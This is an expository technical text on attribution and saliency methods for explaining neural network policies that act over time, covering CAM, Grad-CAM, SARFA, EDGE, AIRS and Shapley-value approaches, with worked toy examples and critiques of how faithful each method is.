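# Saliency and attribution methods for explaining temporal neural network policies

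## Temporal policies and what an attribution map says about them

Attribution methods explain a neural network's output by scoring each part of its input. For an image classifier, the scores form a heat map over pixels, often called a saliency map. For a network that controls a robot arm or a game character, the input is a stretch of recent history, and the scores show which past moments, and which measurements at those moments, contributed to the present decision. Researchers first developed most of these methods for image classifiers and later adapted them to sequences. Much of the testing on sequences has also used classifiers, which label finished recordings, whereas a controller's actions alter what it observes next.

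### Why a policy needs its past

A policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps an agent's observations to an action or to probabilities over actions. The agent is the system that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a list of joint angles, the policy returns an action, and the environment moves to its next state. A rollout is one run of this loop, with its observations and actions in order. In a temporal policy, the action depends on a sequence of observations, not just the latest one.

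A policy often needs more than the latest observation. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes partial observability as a setting where the agent never receives the true state, only an observation whose probabilities depend on that state. In its example, the video game Pong, a single screen shows where the ball and paddles are but not how the ball is moving. A rising ball and a falling ball can produce the same screen, and a policy that reads only that screen must respond identically to both. With two screens, a network can calculate the ball's velocity from its change in position and the elapsed time. The Deep Q-Network, an earlier system for playing Atari games, takes the last four screens. Hausknecht and Stone could not find a game among its 49 that stayed partially observable with four screens, so they made Flickering Pong, which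 hides each screen with probability one half. The policy has to infer the ball's path from the screens that remain visible.

The missing quantity can also be a position. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), a collection of partially observable tasks, includes a version of CartPole (a pole balancing on a moving cart) that hides the positions and leaves the velocities visible. A policy then has to add up velocities over time to work out the positions. Recovering a velocity takes two recent observations, whereas recovering a position by addition takes, in principle, every observation since the start. The missing quantity therefore affects how far back a good policy should look, but it does not determine how far back a trained policy does look. In some of the maze tasks, Morad and colleagues found that agents without memory performed about as well as agents with it, apparently because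 following a wall gets an agent through much of a maze.

### Four ways a network receives history

The simplest arrangement is a fixed window. The network receives the last m observations as a table, and convolutional filters slide along the time axis, each combining a few steps at a time. An observation older than m steps is not an input, so its effect on the output is exactly zero. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) uses this case to check its measure of a policy's look-back. Every step inside the window has a short route to the output, and positions along the time axis of an intermediate layer correspond to stretches of the input until some layer merges those positions.

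A recurrent network reads one observation at a time and carries a state forward, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The two common designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps two state vectors, and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), which keeps one. Both use learned gates to control what they retain. There is no fixed cutoff on how old an observation can be and still affect the decision, but one from ten steps ago can do so only through ten successive updates. If each update passes on 80 per cent of a small change, about 11 per cent is left after ten. A low score for an old observation may therefore mean that the network dropped the information, or that a gate saturated, so that a small change has no effect even though removing the observation would. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) addresses the fading of scores with a cell that uses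 all inputs so far at every step. Because this changes the network, it is little help in explaining an LSTM policy already in use.

Transformers use attention, in which the network computes a weight for each past step in its context and averages the steps' internal representations by those weights. Information from a distant step therefore takes no longer a path through the network than information from a recent one. Using the weights as an explanation requires caution. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other, and cites several studies of language models that cast doubt on attention in particular. Each weight also applies to a whole time step and does not separate the features within it, and beyond the first layer each step's representation already contains a mixture of other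 steps.

State-space layers are recurrent too, but in the basic form their state update is linear, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + C x_t$, with output $y_t = Q h_t$. Influence at lag $\ell$ is the matrix $Q A^{\ell} C$, and the eigenvalues of $A$ determine how quickly it fades. After ten steps, an eigenvalue of 0.9 leaves 35 per cent of the influence and one of 0.99 leaves 90 per cent. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) brought such layers into policies, after a modification that lets the state reset within a training sequence; no influence should cross a reset. Influence is harder to trace in Mamba, a newer design whose update depends on the input, so the rate of fading differs between sequences. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) rewrites the Mamba layer as a form of attention and builds explanation tools on the resulting matrices. *Bridging Human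 and Model Attention* (2026), which concerns vision models and not policies, reports that such studies remain few. Its review lists the selective update, the activation function and the multiplicative gating as obstacles for methods that pass relevance scores backwards through the layers.

### The table-tennis policy and its 88 scores

Gao, Graesser and colleagues (2020), in *Robotic Table Tennis with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a window-type policy to return balls in simulation. The robot has six rotating joints and two sliding ones, and the policy sets a velocity for each joint 100 times a second. Its input is the eight joint positions and the ball's three coordinates over the last 8 time steps, which makes 11 channels. The input includes no velocities, and the system has no separate model to predict where the ball will go, so the policy must extract any information about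 the ball's motion from a window that spans 70 milliseconds from oldest step to newest. The version that plays both forehand and backhand returned 80 per cent of balls thrown across the full width of the table.

Three layers of one-dimensional convolutions read this window along the time axis, treating the 11 channels like the colour channels of an image. The first two layers are gated. Each computes two tables, $o_1$ and $o_2$, and outputs $\tanh(o_1)\,\sigma(o_2)$, where the second factor lies between 0 and 1 and scales the first. An input can therefore affect the output through either factor. The filters combine steps that are 1, 2 and 4 apart in successive layers. The published sizes are consistent with filters that take two steps each. Such filters would shorten the window from eight steps to seven, then five, then one, and would need 976 parameters, close to the 1.0 thousand that Gao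 and colleagues report. If so, the last layer's output has no time axis, and a method that reads timing from a layer's output must use an earlier layer.

Gao and colleagues computed no attribution map for this policy, so the one described here is only an illustration. An attribution map is a table with one score for each time step and input feature. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) defines it this way for classifiers, with each score measuring relevance to one chosen class. The map for the table-tennis policy would have 88 entries, in 8 rows for lags 0 to 7 and 11 columns for the input channels. A lag is the number of time steps between a past observation and the command. For example, the entry for the ball's height at lag 3 is the score of the height the policy received three steps, or 30 milliseconds, before the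 command.

Each map explains one number, the target output. The table-tennis policy outputs eight numbers, so each command has eight maps, with 704 scores in total. Ten milliseconds later there are eight new maps, in which each old observation has moved back one row.

Many methods also require a baseline input, the reference against which they measure contributions. In a toy example, suppose the target output is the ball's velocity along the table, which the network computes by subtracting the oldest position in the window from the newest and dividing by 0.07 seconds. If the ball has moved from 0.85 metres to 0.50, the output is −5 metres per second. Each input's contribution here is its gradient, the change in output per metre of change in that input, multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline.

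| Ball position | Gradient | Contribution, baseline 0 m | Contribution, baseline 0.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest (lag 0), 0.50 m | +14.3 | +7.1 | −5.0 |
| Oldest (lag 7), 0.85 m | −14.3 | −12.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

Velocity appears in the map as a pair of entries with opposite signs in one column, not as an entry of its own, so the signed gradients in that column sum to zero. The oldest position has the largest contribution under one baseline and none under the other, although the network and the input are the same. Even the customary baseline of all zeros needs interpreting. In the simulator's coordinates, zero is the centre of the table, so a row of zeros describes a ball at rest there. But Gao and colleagues normalise the policy's inputs, and if they do so in the usual way, by subtracting the mean, zeros at the network's input represent the average state of the ball and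 arm.

Three families of methods produce such scores, and all three began in image classification. Activation-based methods weight the activations of a late layer by their importance to the output. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first of these, class activation mapping, to find the image regions behind a label. Gradient-based methods take the derivative of the target output with respect to each input value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this derivative to rank pixels in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Perturbation-based methods alter part of the input and run the network again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a picture and recorded how the probability of the correct class fell.

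Some attribution practices developed for images do not suit temporal policies. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest gradient among a pixel's colour channels, which loses little information when the channels are red, green and blue. Doing the same for the table-tennis policy would merge the scores for the ball and the arm. Class activation mapping also gives only one score per position, so it gives at most one per time step and cannot score the 11 columns separately.

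### Faithful maps, plausible maps, and claims about the environment

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that evaluations of explanations often mix up. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. A table-tennis coach would expect the ball's most recent position to matter most and would approve of a map that scored it highest, but that approval isn't evidence of how the network works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a language model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn from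 the highlights when to trust the model, even though the highlights are unrelated to how it works.

A faithful map can differ from a sensible-looking one when a policy plays badly. One training run by Gao and colleagues produced a policy that returned 23.6 per cent of balls on the forehand side and 0.8 per cent on the backhand side. A faithful map of one of its missed backhands might look senseless to a coach, so a map that looked sensible would be suspect. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, because they do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere. This suits policies, since a map may be reliable in mid-rally and unreliable at the moment of impact.

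Even a faithful map supports only claims about the network. Ismail and colleagues built artificial time series in which they knew where the signal lay, and they caution that a classifier may not use all of it. Conversely, an attribution can credit an input the network ignores if that input predicts one it uses. For example, a joint's position at one moment predicts its position a hundredth of a second later. If the network reads only the newest position, an attribution that is true to the model gives the previous one a score of zero, while one that is true to the data gives it some credit because it carries nearly the same information. The terms come from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who argue that the right choice depends on the application. An attribution meant to explain what a policy's network computes has to be true to the model.

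Inputs can also affect the action through the environment. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, represent these effects in a causal graph. Some arrows lead from the state to the action and belong to the policy, while others link features of the state to one another or link one state to the next. In their example, a policy decides how much to irrigate a field from humidity, crop weight and radiation. Humidity affects the amount of water directly, and also indirectly by changing the crop weight. An ordinary attribution map holds crop weight fixed, so it shows only the direct effect. Wang and colleagues estimate the total effect, but they need to know the structure of the graph in advance, and an error in it would carry through to the scores. They call the usual saliency methods associational, which seems a little harsh on methods that change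 an input and run the network again, since that is an intervention, though only on the network.

In table tennis, claims about the network and claims about the whole rollout can disagree. The ball's position 200 milliseconds ago lies outside the input window, so its direct influence on the present command is exactly zero. But it affected earlier commands, which moved the arm, and the arm's position is inside the window. The zero therefore doesn't hold for the rollout as a whole. Lags also need careful interpretation, because the simulator can delay measurements of the ball and the joints by separate random amounts. A high score at lag 3 refers to the fourth-newest row of the input, which may hold a ball position older than 30 milliseconds.

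## Choosing what to explain: an action, a value estimate or an episode's outcome

Most policies have several outputs that could be explained. The table-tennis policy has one for each joint, while a policy that selects from a list of actions, such as the buttons on a game controller, computes a score for each action. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of the reward still to come. Maps of these outputs can differ at the same moment without any of them being wrong, because each map explains a different output.

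### Scores, probabilities and differences

A policy that chooses from a list of actions usually converts its scores to probabilities with softmax, which gives action $i$ with score $z_i$ the probability $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. An input that adds the same amount to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

A toy policy has three actions and three inputs, A, B and C. Removing A lowers every action's score by 1.5. Removing B lowers only the score for left, also by 1.5. Removing C raises the score for right by 3.

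| | Left | Stay | Right | Probability of left | Top action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs present | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 | Left |
| Without A | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.67 | Left |
| Without B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.31 | Stay |
| Without C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.24 | Right |

A map of left's score gives A and B 1.5 each and C zero. Yet removing A leaves the policy's choice of left unchanged, while removing C makes it go right. A map of left's probability fits this behaviour better, giving A zero, B 0.36 and C 0.42. The remaining option is to map the difference between two actions' scores. The map for left minus stay gives credit only to B, while the map for left minus right gives B 1.5 and C 3. A difference therefore explains why the policy chose one action over a particular alternative, which the user has to specify.

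Gradient maps of an action's probability fade when the policy is most certain. The derivative of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.22 when $p$ is 0.67 but only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. The difference between the scores of the chosen action and the second-best action avoids this problem because it doesn't pass through softmax, so it is a sensible default for gradient maps of a discrete choice.

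For continuous actions, the policy typically outputs the mean of a bell-shaped distribution, and this mean is the natural quantity to explain. Large contributions can cancel to give a mean near zero, so the map may show large contributions even for a joint that stands still. Some policies also output the distribution's spread, and a map of the mean misses any input that affects only the spread.

### A value estimate is a prediction

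Reinforcement learning trains an agent on rewards, and the return is the total reward from a given moment on, often with later rewards counting for less. A value estimate predicts the return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses two small games to show that an attribution map of this estimate explains neither the agent's behaviour nor its performance, even though the estimate seems to sum up in one number how well the agent is doing. A Shapley value is the average change in an output when one input becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known.

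The first game is a grid where the best move is north from all four starting or intermediate squares. The value of going north is 8 from the two squares farther from the goal and 9 from the two nearer ones. With neither coordinate known, the predicted value is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the farther row lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not the column is known, so the row coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north from either row, so hiding the row would not change its moves or its return.

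Tic-tac-toe produces the opposite error when the opponent has marked two squares and the agent must block. An optimal agent always draws against this opponent, so the value is zero in every position. Every square therefore gets a score of zero, including the two that the agent must see to avoid losing. In both games, the value estimate is for an agent that keeps acting with full observations, so hiding an input from the calculation never changes what the agent does.

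Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three things a user might want to explain: behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In their example, a car that follows road signs reaches a junction where both turns lead to the destination by equally short routes. The direction on the sign explains why the car turned right, but not the length of the trip, which would have been the same either way. The car ignores the distance on the sign, but that distance would help an observer predict how far the car has to go.

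Even when explaining behaviour, the scores depend on what the car would do if part of the sign were hidden. If the car follows the direction when it is visible and picks a turn at random when the direction is hidden, the direction gets 0.5 of the probability of turning right and the distance gets 0. If either the direction or the distance alone would be enough to make the car turn right, each gets 0.25. Explaining the outcome also requires an estimate of the return the agent would collect if it had to act without the input. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the three targets and also uses expected return as the outcome.

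A value map is still useful for explaining the value estimate. If the estimate drops in the middle of a rally, the map can show which observations lowered it, and these may be older than the ones that drive the action.

### SARFA: scoring what matters to the chosen action

The problem with input A also arises in chess. In one position, the chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen takes no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the expected result of every move. Earlier, Greydanus and colleagues compared value estimates or whole sets of action probabilities, and Iyer and colleagues compared the chosen action's raw score, so their methods highlight White's queen. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which is designed to leave such pieces out.

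SARFA uses Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The method perturbs one feature, for example by removing a chess piece, to get a new state $s'$. It then computes two terms for the chosen action $\hat a$:

- Specificity is $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$, where $P$ is a softmax over the Q-values. A change that affects all actions equally gives zero.
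- Relevance is $K = 1/(1 + D_{KL})$. Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the softmax over the other actions moves when the feature changes. $K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled.

The feature's score is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, $S = 2K\Delta p/(K + \Delta p)$, which is low if either term is low. With the toy scores as Q-values, A scores 0. B has $\Delta p = 0.36$ and $K = 1$, so it scores 0.53. C has a larger effect on the probability, $\Delta p = 0.42$, but it acts through the score for right, which lowers $K$ to 0.55, so SARFA gives it 0.48 and ranks it below B.

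Whether that ranking is correct depends on the question. C does little to explain what makes left attractive, but it is the only reason the policy didn't go right. Puri and colleagues treat a black pawn in their chess position as irrelevant because removing it mainly improves a different bishop move. Someone asking why Stockfish didn't play that other move would want to see the pawn, and a score difference would show it. The softmax also makes SARFA sensitive to reward units, so multiplying every reward by ten changes the map but not the best action.

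Puri and colleagues gave fifteen puzzles to 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000, with or without a map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The SARFA paper describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than no map, but its own figures contradict this. For a second test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's scores reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a marked piece outscored an unmarked one about 92 per cent of the time. Removing a random unimportant piece did not change the AUC. The harmonic mean of SARFA's two terms also did better than either term alone.

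These results are good for a hint system but are weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map that points to the winning tactic helps a player however the program found the move. Jacovi and Goldberg call agreement with experts "plausibility". The tests also didn't use a neural policy. They used a version of Stockfish that searches ahead and evaluates positions with a heuristic, and each test used a single board position with no history. Puri and colleagues offer only example maps for neural agents that play Go and Atari games.

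SARFA's formula can be applied to past time steps, but Puri and colleagues list limitations that would matter there. SARFA perturbs features one at a time and ignores dependencies between them. Altering one old ball position in the table-tennis window would produce a path that no ball could follow. Because the perturbations remove information, SARFA also can't assign importance to an absence, such as the empty square that makes a chess move possible.

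### Which steps decided the episode

A developer whose agent has lost a game may want to know which actions lost it, rather than why the agent took any particular action. The target is then the return of a whole episode (one rollout from start to finish), and each time step gets a score.

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains an episode's outcome by fitting a surrogate, a second model that predicts the episode's final reward from its recorded states and actions. The method needs no access to the policy network or to any value estimate. A recurrent network first encodes each step. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs are likely to have similar outputs, then turns the encodings into one number per step, using similarities both between steps and between whole episodes. A linear regression then predicts the reward as $y = \sum_t w_t f_t + \text{noise}$, where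 $f_t$ is the number for step $t$ and the weight $w_t$ is the step's importance.

In the main version, the weights are the same for every episode, so they form a global explanation. If step 40 has a high weight, that weight applies whatever happened at step 40 in a particular episode. To explain single episodes, Guo and colleagues suggest either adding the steps that correlate strongly with the globally important ones or computing the weights with a small network.

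In 2023, Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, objected that global scores are too generic for debugging one run. Their surrogate predicts the return as

$$r = \sum_i \theta(x_i)\, g(x_i) + b,$$

where $x_i$ is a recurrent network's encoding of the states up to step $i$, and $\theta$ and $g$ are both neural networks. Because $\theta$ depends on the encoding, each episode has its own weights. A filter first discards steps whose states correlate little with the final reward, by default half the episode, and the absolute value of $\theta(x_i)$ is the importance of each step that remains.

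This score measures a step's weight rather than its contribution, so a step with a large $\theta$ and a $g$ near zero ranks as important even though it adds almost nothing to the predicted return. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so we can't tell from a high score whether the step helped or hurt. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem when they repaired an agent for selfish mining, a way of cheating at cryptocurrency mining. They forced a different, random action in each of the five states that AIRS selected most often. Reward rose for two states and fell for three. Changing the action in only the two states where reward had risen raised the average reward by 0.301.

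### Testing the step scores

Both teams tested the scores on agents acting in simulated environments. Guo and colleagues take the longest unbroken run among the top-ranked steps, replay the episode up to the start of that run, substitute random actions during it, and then let the policy finish. To get the fidelity score, they divide the run's share of the episode by the reward change as a share of the largest possible change, and take the logarithm. A run that covers 5 per cent of the episode and shifts the reward by half the maximum scores $\ln(0.05/0.5) = -2.3$, and lower is better. EDGE did best in all three games, which were Pong and two contests between simulated humanoids.

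They also used the explanations to attack the policies. From 2,000 winning episodes per game, they found the 30 steps that ranked highest overall, then forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. The win rate in Pong fell by 65.5 percentage points with EDGE's steps and by 30.3 with those of the best alternative. In the other two games the drops were much closer, at 35.1 against 33.9 points and 43.5 against 41.2, and the differences were well within the variation between runs. The comparison doesn't include 30 steps picked at random, so it is hard to say how much of each drop any disruption would have caused. Using the explanations to repair the policies had a smaller effect. Replaying lost games with random actions at the critical steps, and storing the actions that led to a win, raised win rates by between 1.2 and 2.9 points.

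Yu and colleagues do use random choice as a baseline. Their measure, the relative reward difference, divides the reward change from randomising actions at the selected steps by the change from randomising actions at steps picked at random. A value of 1 means the explanation does no better than chance. AIRS scored highest in all four applications: driving, malware mutation, selfish mining and attacks that spread through a computer network. Its margin was sometimes small. On randomly generated networks, AIRS scored 1.066 and the next best method scored 1.033, while five of the seven alternatives scored below 1. When the researchers randomised six steps in selfish mining or 30 per cent of a driving episode, every method scored below 1, possibly because long stretches of random action end an episode early wherever they occur.

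The best evidence for AIRS comes from its use in finding faults in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, a simulator for network attacks. AIRS picked out a step in the middle of one failed episode. Yu and colleagues replayed the episode with one random action at that step, and the agent went on to take over the whole network. They found that the original agent kept attacking machines it already controlled. The simulator rewarded these attacks and didn't penalise the time they took. Correcting both faults and training new agents raised the success rate from 80.5 to 92.5 per cent on random networks and from 89.3 to 99.7 per cent on chain-shaped ones. Microsoft acknowledged the reports. The replay and retraining confirmed the problem that AIRS had helped to find.

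### What a surrogate leaves out

EDGE and AIRS explain a model of the returns that doesn't use the policy's weights, so two policies with different internals would get the same explanation if they produced the same episodes. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the scores are true to the data. The scores rank moments but don't show which observations the policy relied on at each one.

A step can predict an episode's outcome without having determined it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlights the last few steps, where the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues attribute the miss to the agent being out of position. That is surely right, but the mistake that put it there came earlier, and by the final step the ball may be out of reach whatever the agent does.

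The reverse can happen too. Suppose a car brakes correctly before the same barrier in every recorded episode. Braking there is vital, but because the car always does it, the surrogate has no crash to learn from. The filter in AIRS makes this worse because it discards steps whose states correlate little with the reward, on the grounds that they are common to most episodes and therefore unimportant.

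Changing the action at each step in turn and replaying the episode avoids both errors but takes much longer. For 500 driving episodes, Yu and colleagues report 512,176 seconds for this exhaustive search, nearly six days, against 791 for AIRS. For selfish mining, with episodes of about 15 steps, the search took 1,075 seconds against 144. That is two seconds per episode, which seems fast enough for debugging after the fact, though they call it unacceptable. They compare only running times. Checking whether the two approaches pick the same steps would have shown directly how much the surrogate misses.

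*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates methods that work from recorded episodes, such as EDGE and AIRS, from those that interact with the environment. StateMask, by Cheng and colleagues, interacts with the environment. According to *RICE* (2024), it uses a second network that learns when it can replace the agent's action with a random one while keeping the final reward as close as possible to the original. Steps where it can do so are not critical. This tests the effect of actions during training instead of inferring it from past returns, but it requires a simulator or another setting where random actions are safe.

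### Which demonstrations the policy learned from

A policy trained by imitation learns from recordings of an expert. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames*, use a method called R2RISE to find which parts of the recordings made the policy good. They hide random parts of the recordings, train a new policy on the rest, and measure its average return in the environment. After many repetitions, a frame's score is, up to a constant, the sum of the returns of all policies whose training data included it.

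The experiments tested two imitation methods on the Atari games Breakout and BeamRider, using 20 demonstrations of 1,000 frames each, scored in blocks of ten frames. In BeamRider, policies trained on the highest-scoring frames always did better than those trained on the same number of low-scoring frames. In Breakout, the advantage lasted until the training set included about 60 per cent of the frames. Frames chosen using scores from the simpler method were also useful for training with the other, which suggests that the scores describe the demonstrations more than any particular network.

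The drawback is the amount of retraining. Zheng and colleagues trained 100 policies for each combination of five random seeds and five masking levels, or 2,500 for one imitation method on one game. They concede that this is impractical if a single policy takes days to train. A high score also doesn't show which observations the finished policy uses in a given decision.

Someone starting from a question can choose the target as follows.

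| Question | Target output |
|---|---|
| Why did the policy choose left over right? | Left's score minus right's score |
| What made left likely among all the actions? | Left's probability, or SARFA's score to discount effects on other actions |
| Why did this joint move at this speed? | Mean of that joint's command |
| Why is the predicted return high or low? | Value estimate |
| Which steps decided this episode? | Episode return, confirmed by replaying with changed actions |
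| Which demonstrations made the policy good? | Return of policies retrained on parts of the data |

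## Class activation maps over time

Scoring time steps for a chosen target output takes the least computation when the scores come directly from the network's own activations. Each layer of a convolutional network that slides its filters along time produces a table of activations with a time axis. Class activation mapping (CAM) converts the last of these tables into one score per time step without computing gradients. Grad-CAM also works on networks that CAM does not fit, including most policies, but it requires one backward pass.

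### A map from the last layer's weights

CAM requires a particular ending to the network. Let $A_k(t)$ be the activation of filter $k$ at position $t$ in the last convolutional layer, which has $T$ positions. Global average pooling replaces each filter's activations by their mean over time, and the output layer then adds up the means with one weight $w_k$ per filter. Because these are all sums, their order can change:

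$$y = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t A_k(t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t M(t), \qquad M(t) = \sum_k w_k A_k(t)$$

The output is the mean of the map $M(t)$ over time, plus a constant bias if the output layer has one. The bias is not attributed to any time step.

Suppose a toy policy has two filters and four positions. Its score for going left weights the filters by 1 and −0.5, and its score for going right weights them by 1 and 0.

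| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Filter 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Map for left | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| Map for right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Left minus right | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.50 |

The score for left is 0.25. Steps 2 and 3 raise it, while steps 1 and 4 lower it. The policy goes right because that score is higher, and the bottom row shows that the difference comes from steps 1 and 4. Steps 2 and 3 have the highest values in both maps, but they raise both scores equally. Subtracting one action's map from the other's gives the map of the score difference, because the map is linear in the output weights.

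In *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Yan and Oates (2016) applied CAM to time series classifiers. Their network has three convolutional layers and no downsampling, so the map has as many positions as the input. They sum the activations instead of averaging them as in the formula above, which makes the map sum to the class score and leaves its shape unchanged. On 44 datasets, this network had the lowest average error per class of the eleven methods they compared.

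One of those datasets, CBF, contains three shapes of curve, and the network classified its whole test set correctly. The maps highlight a sharp drop for the first class, a sharp rise followed by a gentle decline for the second, and a long plateau for the third. A person would probably describe the shapes in the same way. But Wang and colleagues didn't alter the highlighted stretches to see whether the predicted class changed, so these examples show that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful. Each series also had only one variable, so one score per time step was a complete map.

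### Grad-CAM for a policy without pooling

Average pooling suits a classifier because it makes the position of a pattern nearly irrelevant. A heartbeat with an abnormal spike is abnormal whether the spike comes early or late in the recording. But a policy's output usually needs to depend on when something happened. If the table-tennis policy averaged over its window, a pattern in the ball's path would have almost the same effect on the command whether it was at the start or the end of the window. Policies therefore tend to pass the whole table of activations to further layers, which can treat each position differently, so CAM has no single weight per filter to use.

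Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2017, gets the weights from gradients. The derivative $\partial y/\partial A_k(t)$ is the rate at which the target output changes with one activation. Grad-CAM averages it over time to get a weight for each filter, then combines the activations as CAM does:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(t)}, \qquad G(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(t)\Big)$$

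The ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Nothing in the formula depends on what comes after the convolutions, provided that it is differentiable.

In the toy policy, each derivative is the filter's output weight divided by the four positions, so the weights for left are 0.25 and −0.125. The weighted sums are (−0.125, 0.25, 0.5, −0.375), which is the CAM map divided by four. The ReLU then gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0). Step 4, the strongest evidence against going left, now has the same score as a step with no effect. The scores now sum to 0.75, three times the output. The map for left minus right becomes zero everywhere, because every step that mattered to the choice counted against left. Leaving out the ReLU and plotting the two signs in different colours avoids this.

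Averaging the gradients can lose more information in a policy. With pooling, a filter's gradient is the same at every position, so averaging loses nothing, but without pooling the gradient can change sign along the window. In the earlier toy example of the ball's velocity, if one filter passes the ball's position through unchanged, the gradients at the newest and oldest positions are equal and opposite. They average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives every step a score of zero even though the output is −5 metres per second.

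When a filter's gradients change sign across the window, their average is a poor guide to how the policy uses the filter, so it helps to inspect the gradients before averaging them for Grad-CAM. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient, without averaging first, gives contributions that add up to the output. A filter that detects motion within its own width would also avoid the problem, since later layers wouldn't need to compare distant positions.

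The gated layers of the table-tennis policy use a $\tanh$ activation, which can be negative, so a filter with a negative weight counts as evidence for the output when its activation is also negative. In many image networks the activations are never negative, and the sign of the weight alone determines whether a filter contributes for or against the output.

### A steering command has no evidence against it

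A negative contribution makes a discrete action less attractive, but it lowers the value of a continuous command, which may be the direction the policy chose. Suppose positive steering means right and negative means left. Reversing the signs of both weights in the toy policy's score for left gives an output of −0.25, a slight turn to the left, and the map before the ReLU is (0.125, −0.25, −0.5, 0.375). The ReLU keeps steps 1 and 4, which pushed to the right, and removes the two steps that produced the turn. The user can either keep both signs or, when the command is negative, explain the negated command.

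*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno et al., 2024) applied a method related to Grad-CAM to a policy with continuous actions. The agent drives solo time trials in the video game Gran Turismo 7. Ten times a second, it changes the steering angle by up to 3 degrees in either direction and sets a single value for throttle or brake. On each of three tracks, it beat the fastest lap among more than 130,000 human players.

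They modified Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM's coarse map with a finer map of pixel gradients, for reinforcement learning. The target output is the change in steering angle, and the published images show the positive gradients. On a long straight at the Monza circuit, the highlighted pixels lie far ahead, along the horizon and the tree line. In a chicane, a pair of opposite bends in quick succession, they lie on the nearby kerbs, first at the inside of the immediate bend and then on the opposite side.

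This map has a height and a width but no time axis. The convolutions read one 64-by-64 image of the current moment. The policy receives all its information about the past among 17 numbers that bypass the convolutions, which include the steering angles of the last three steps and the car's velocity and acceleration. Grad-CAM scores only what passes through the layer it reads, so none of these numbers can appear in the map, however much the policy relies on them. The policy does seem to rely on some of them, since lap times got worse when Vasco and colleagues removed the velocities from the inputs.

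The pictures also highlight the rear-view mirror, and Vasco and colleagues suggest that the agent uses it to work out where it is on the track. That is reasonable, but they report that the agent still achieves super-human lap times without any mirror information. It may therefore use the mirror when it has one, without needing it to drive that fast. They also compare the shift between distant and nearby features to the gaze of human drivers. This comparison is reasonable too, but the resemblance is again a matter of plausibility.

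### How finely a map can resolve time

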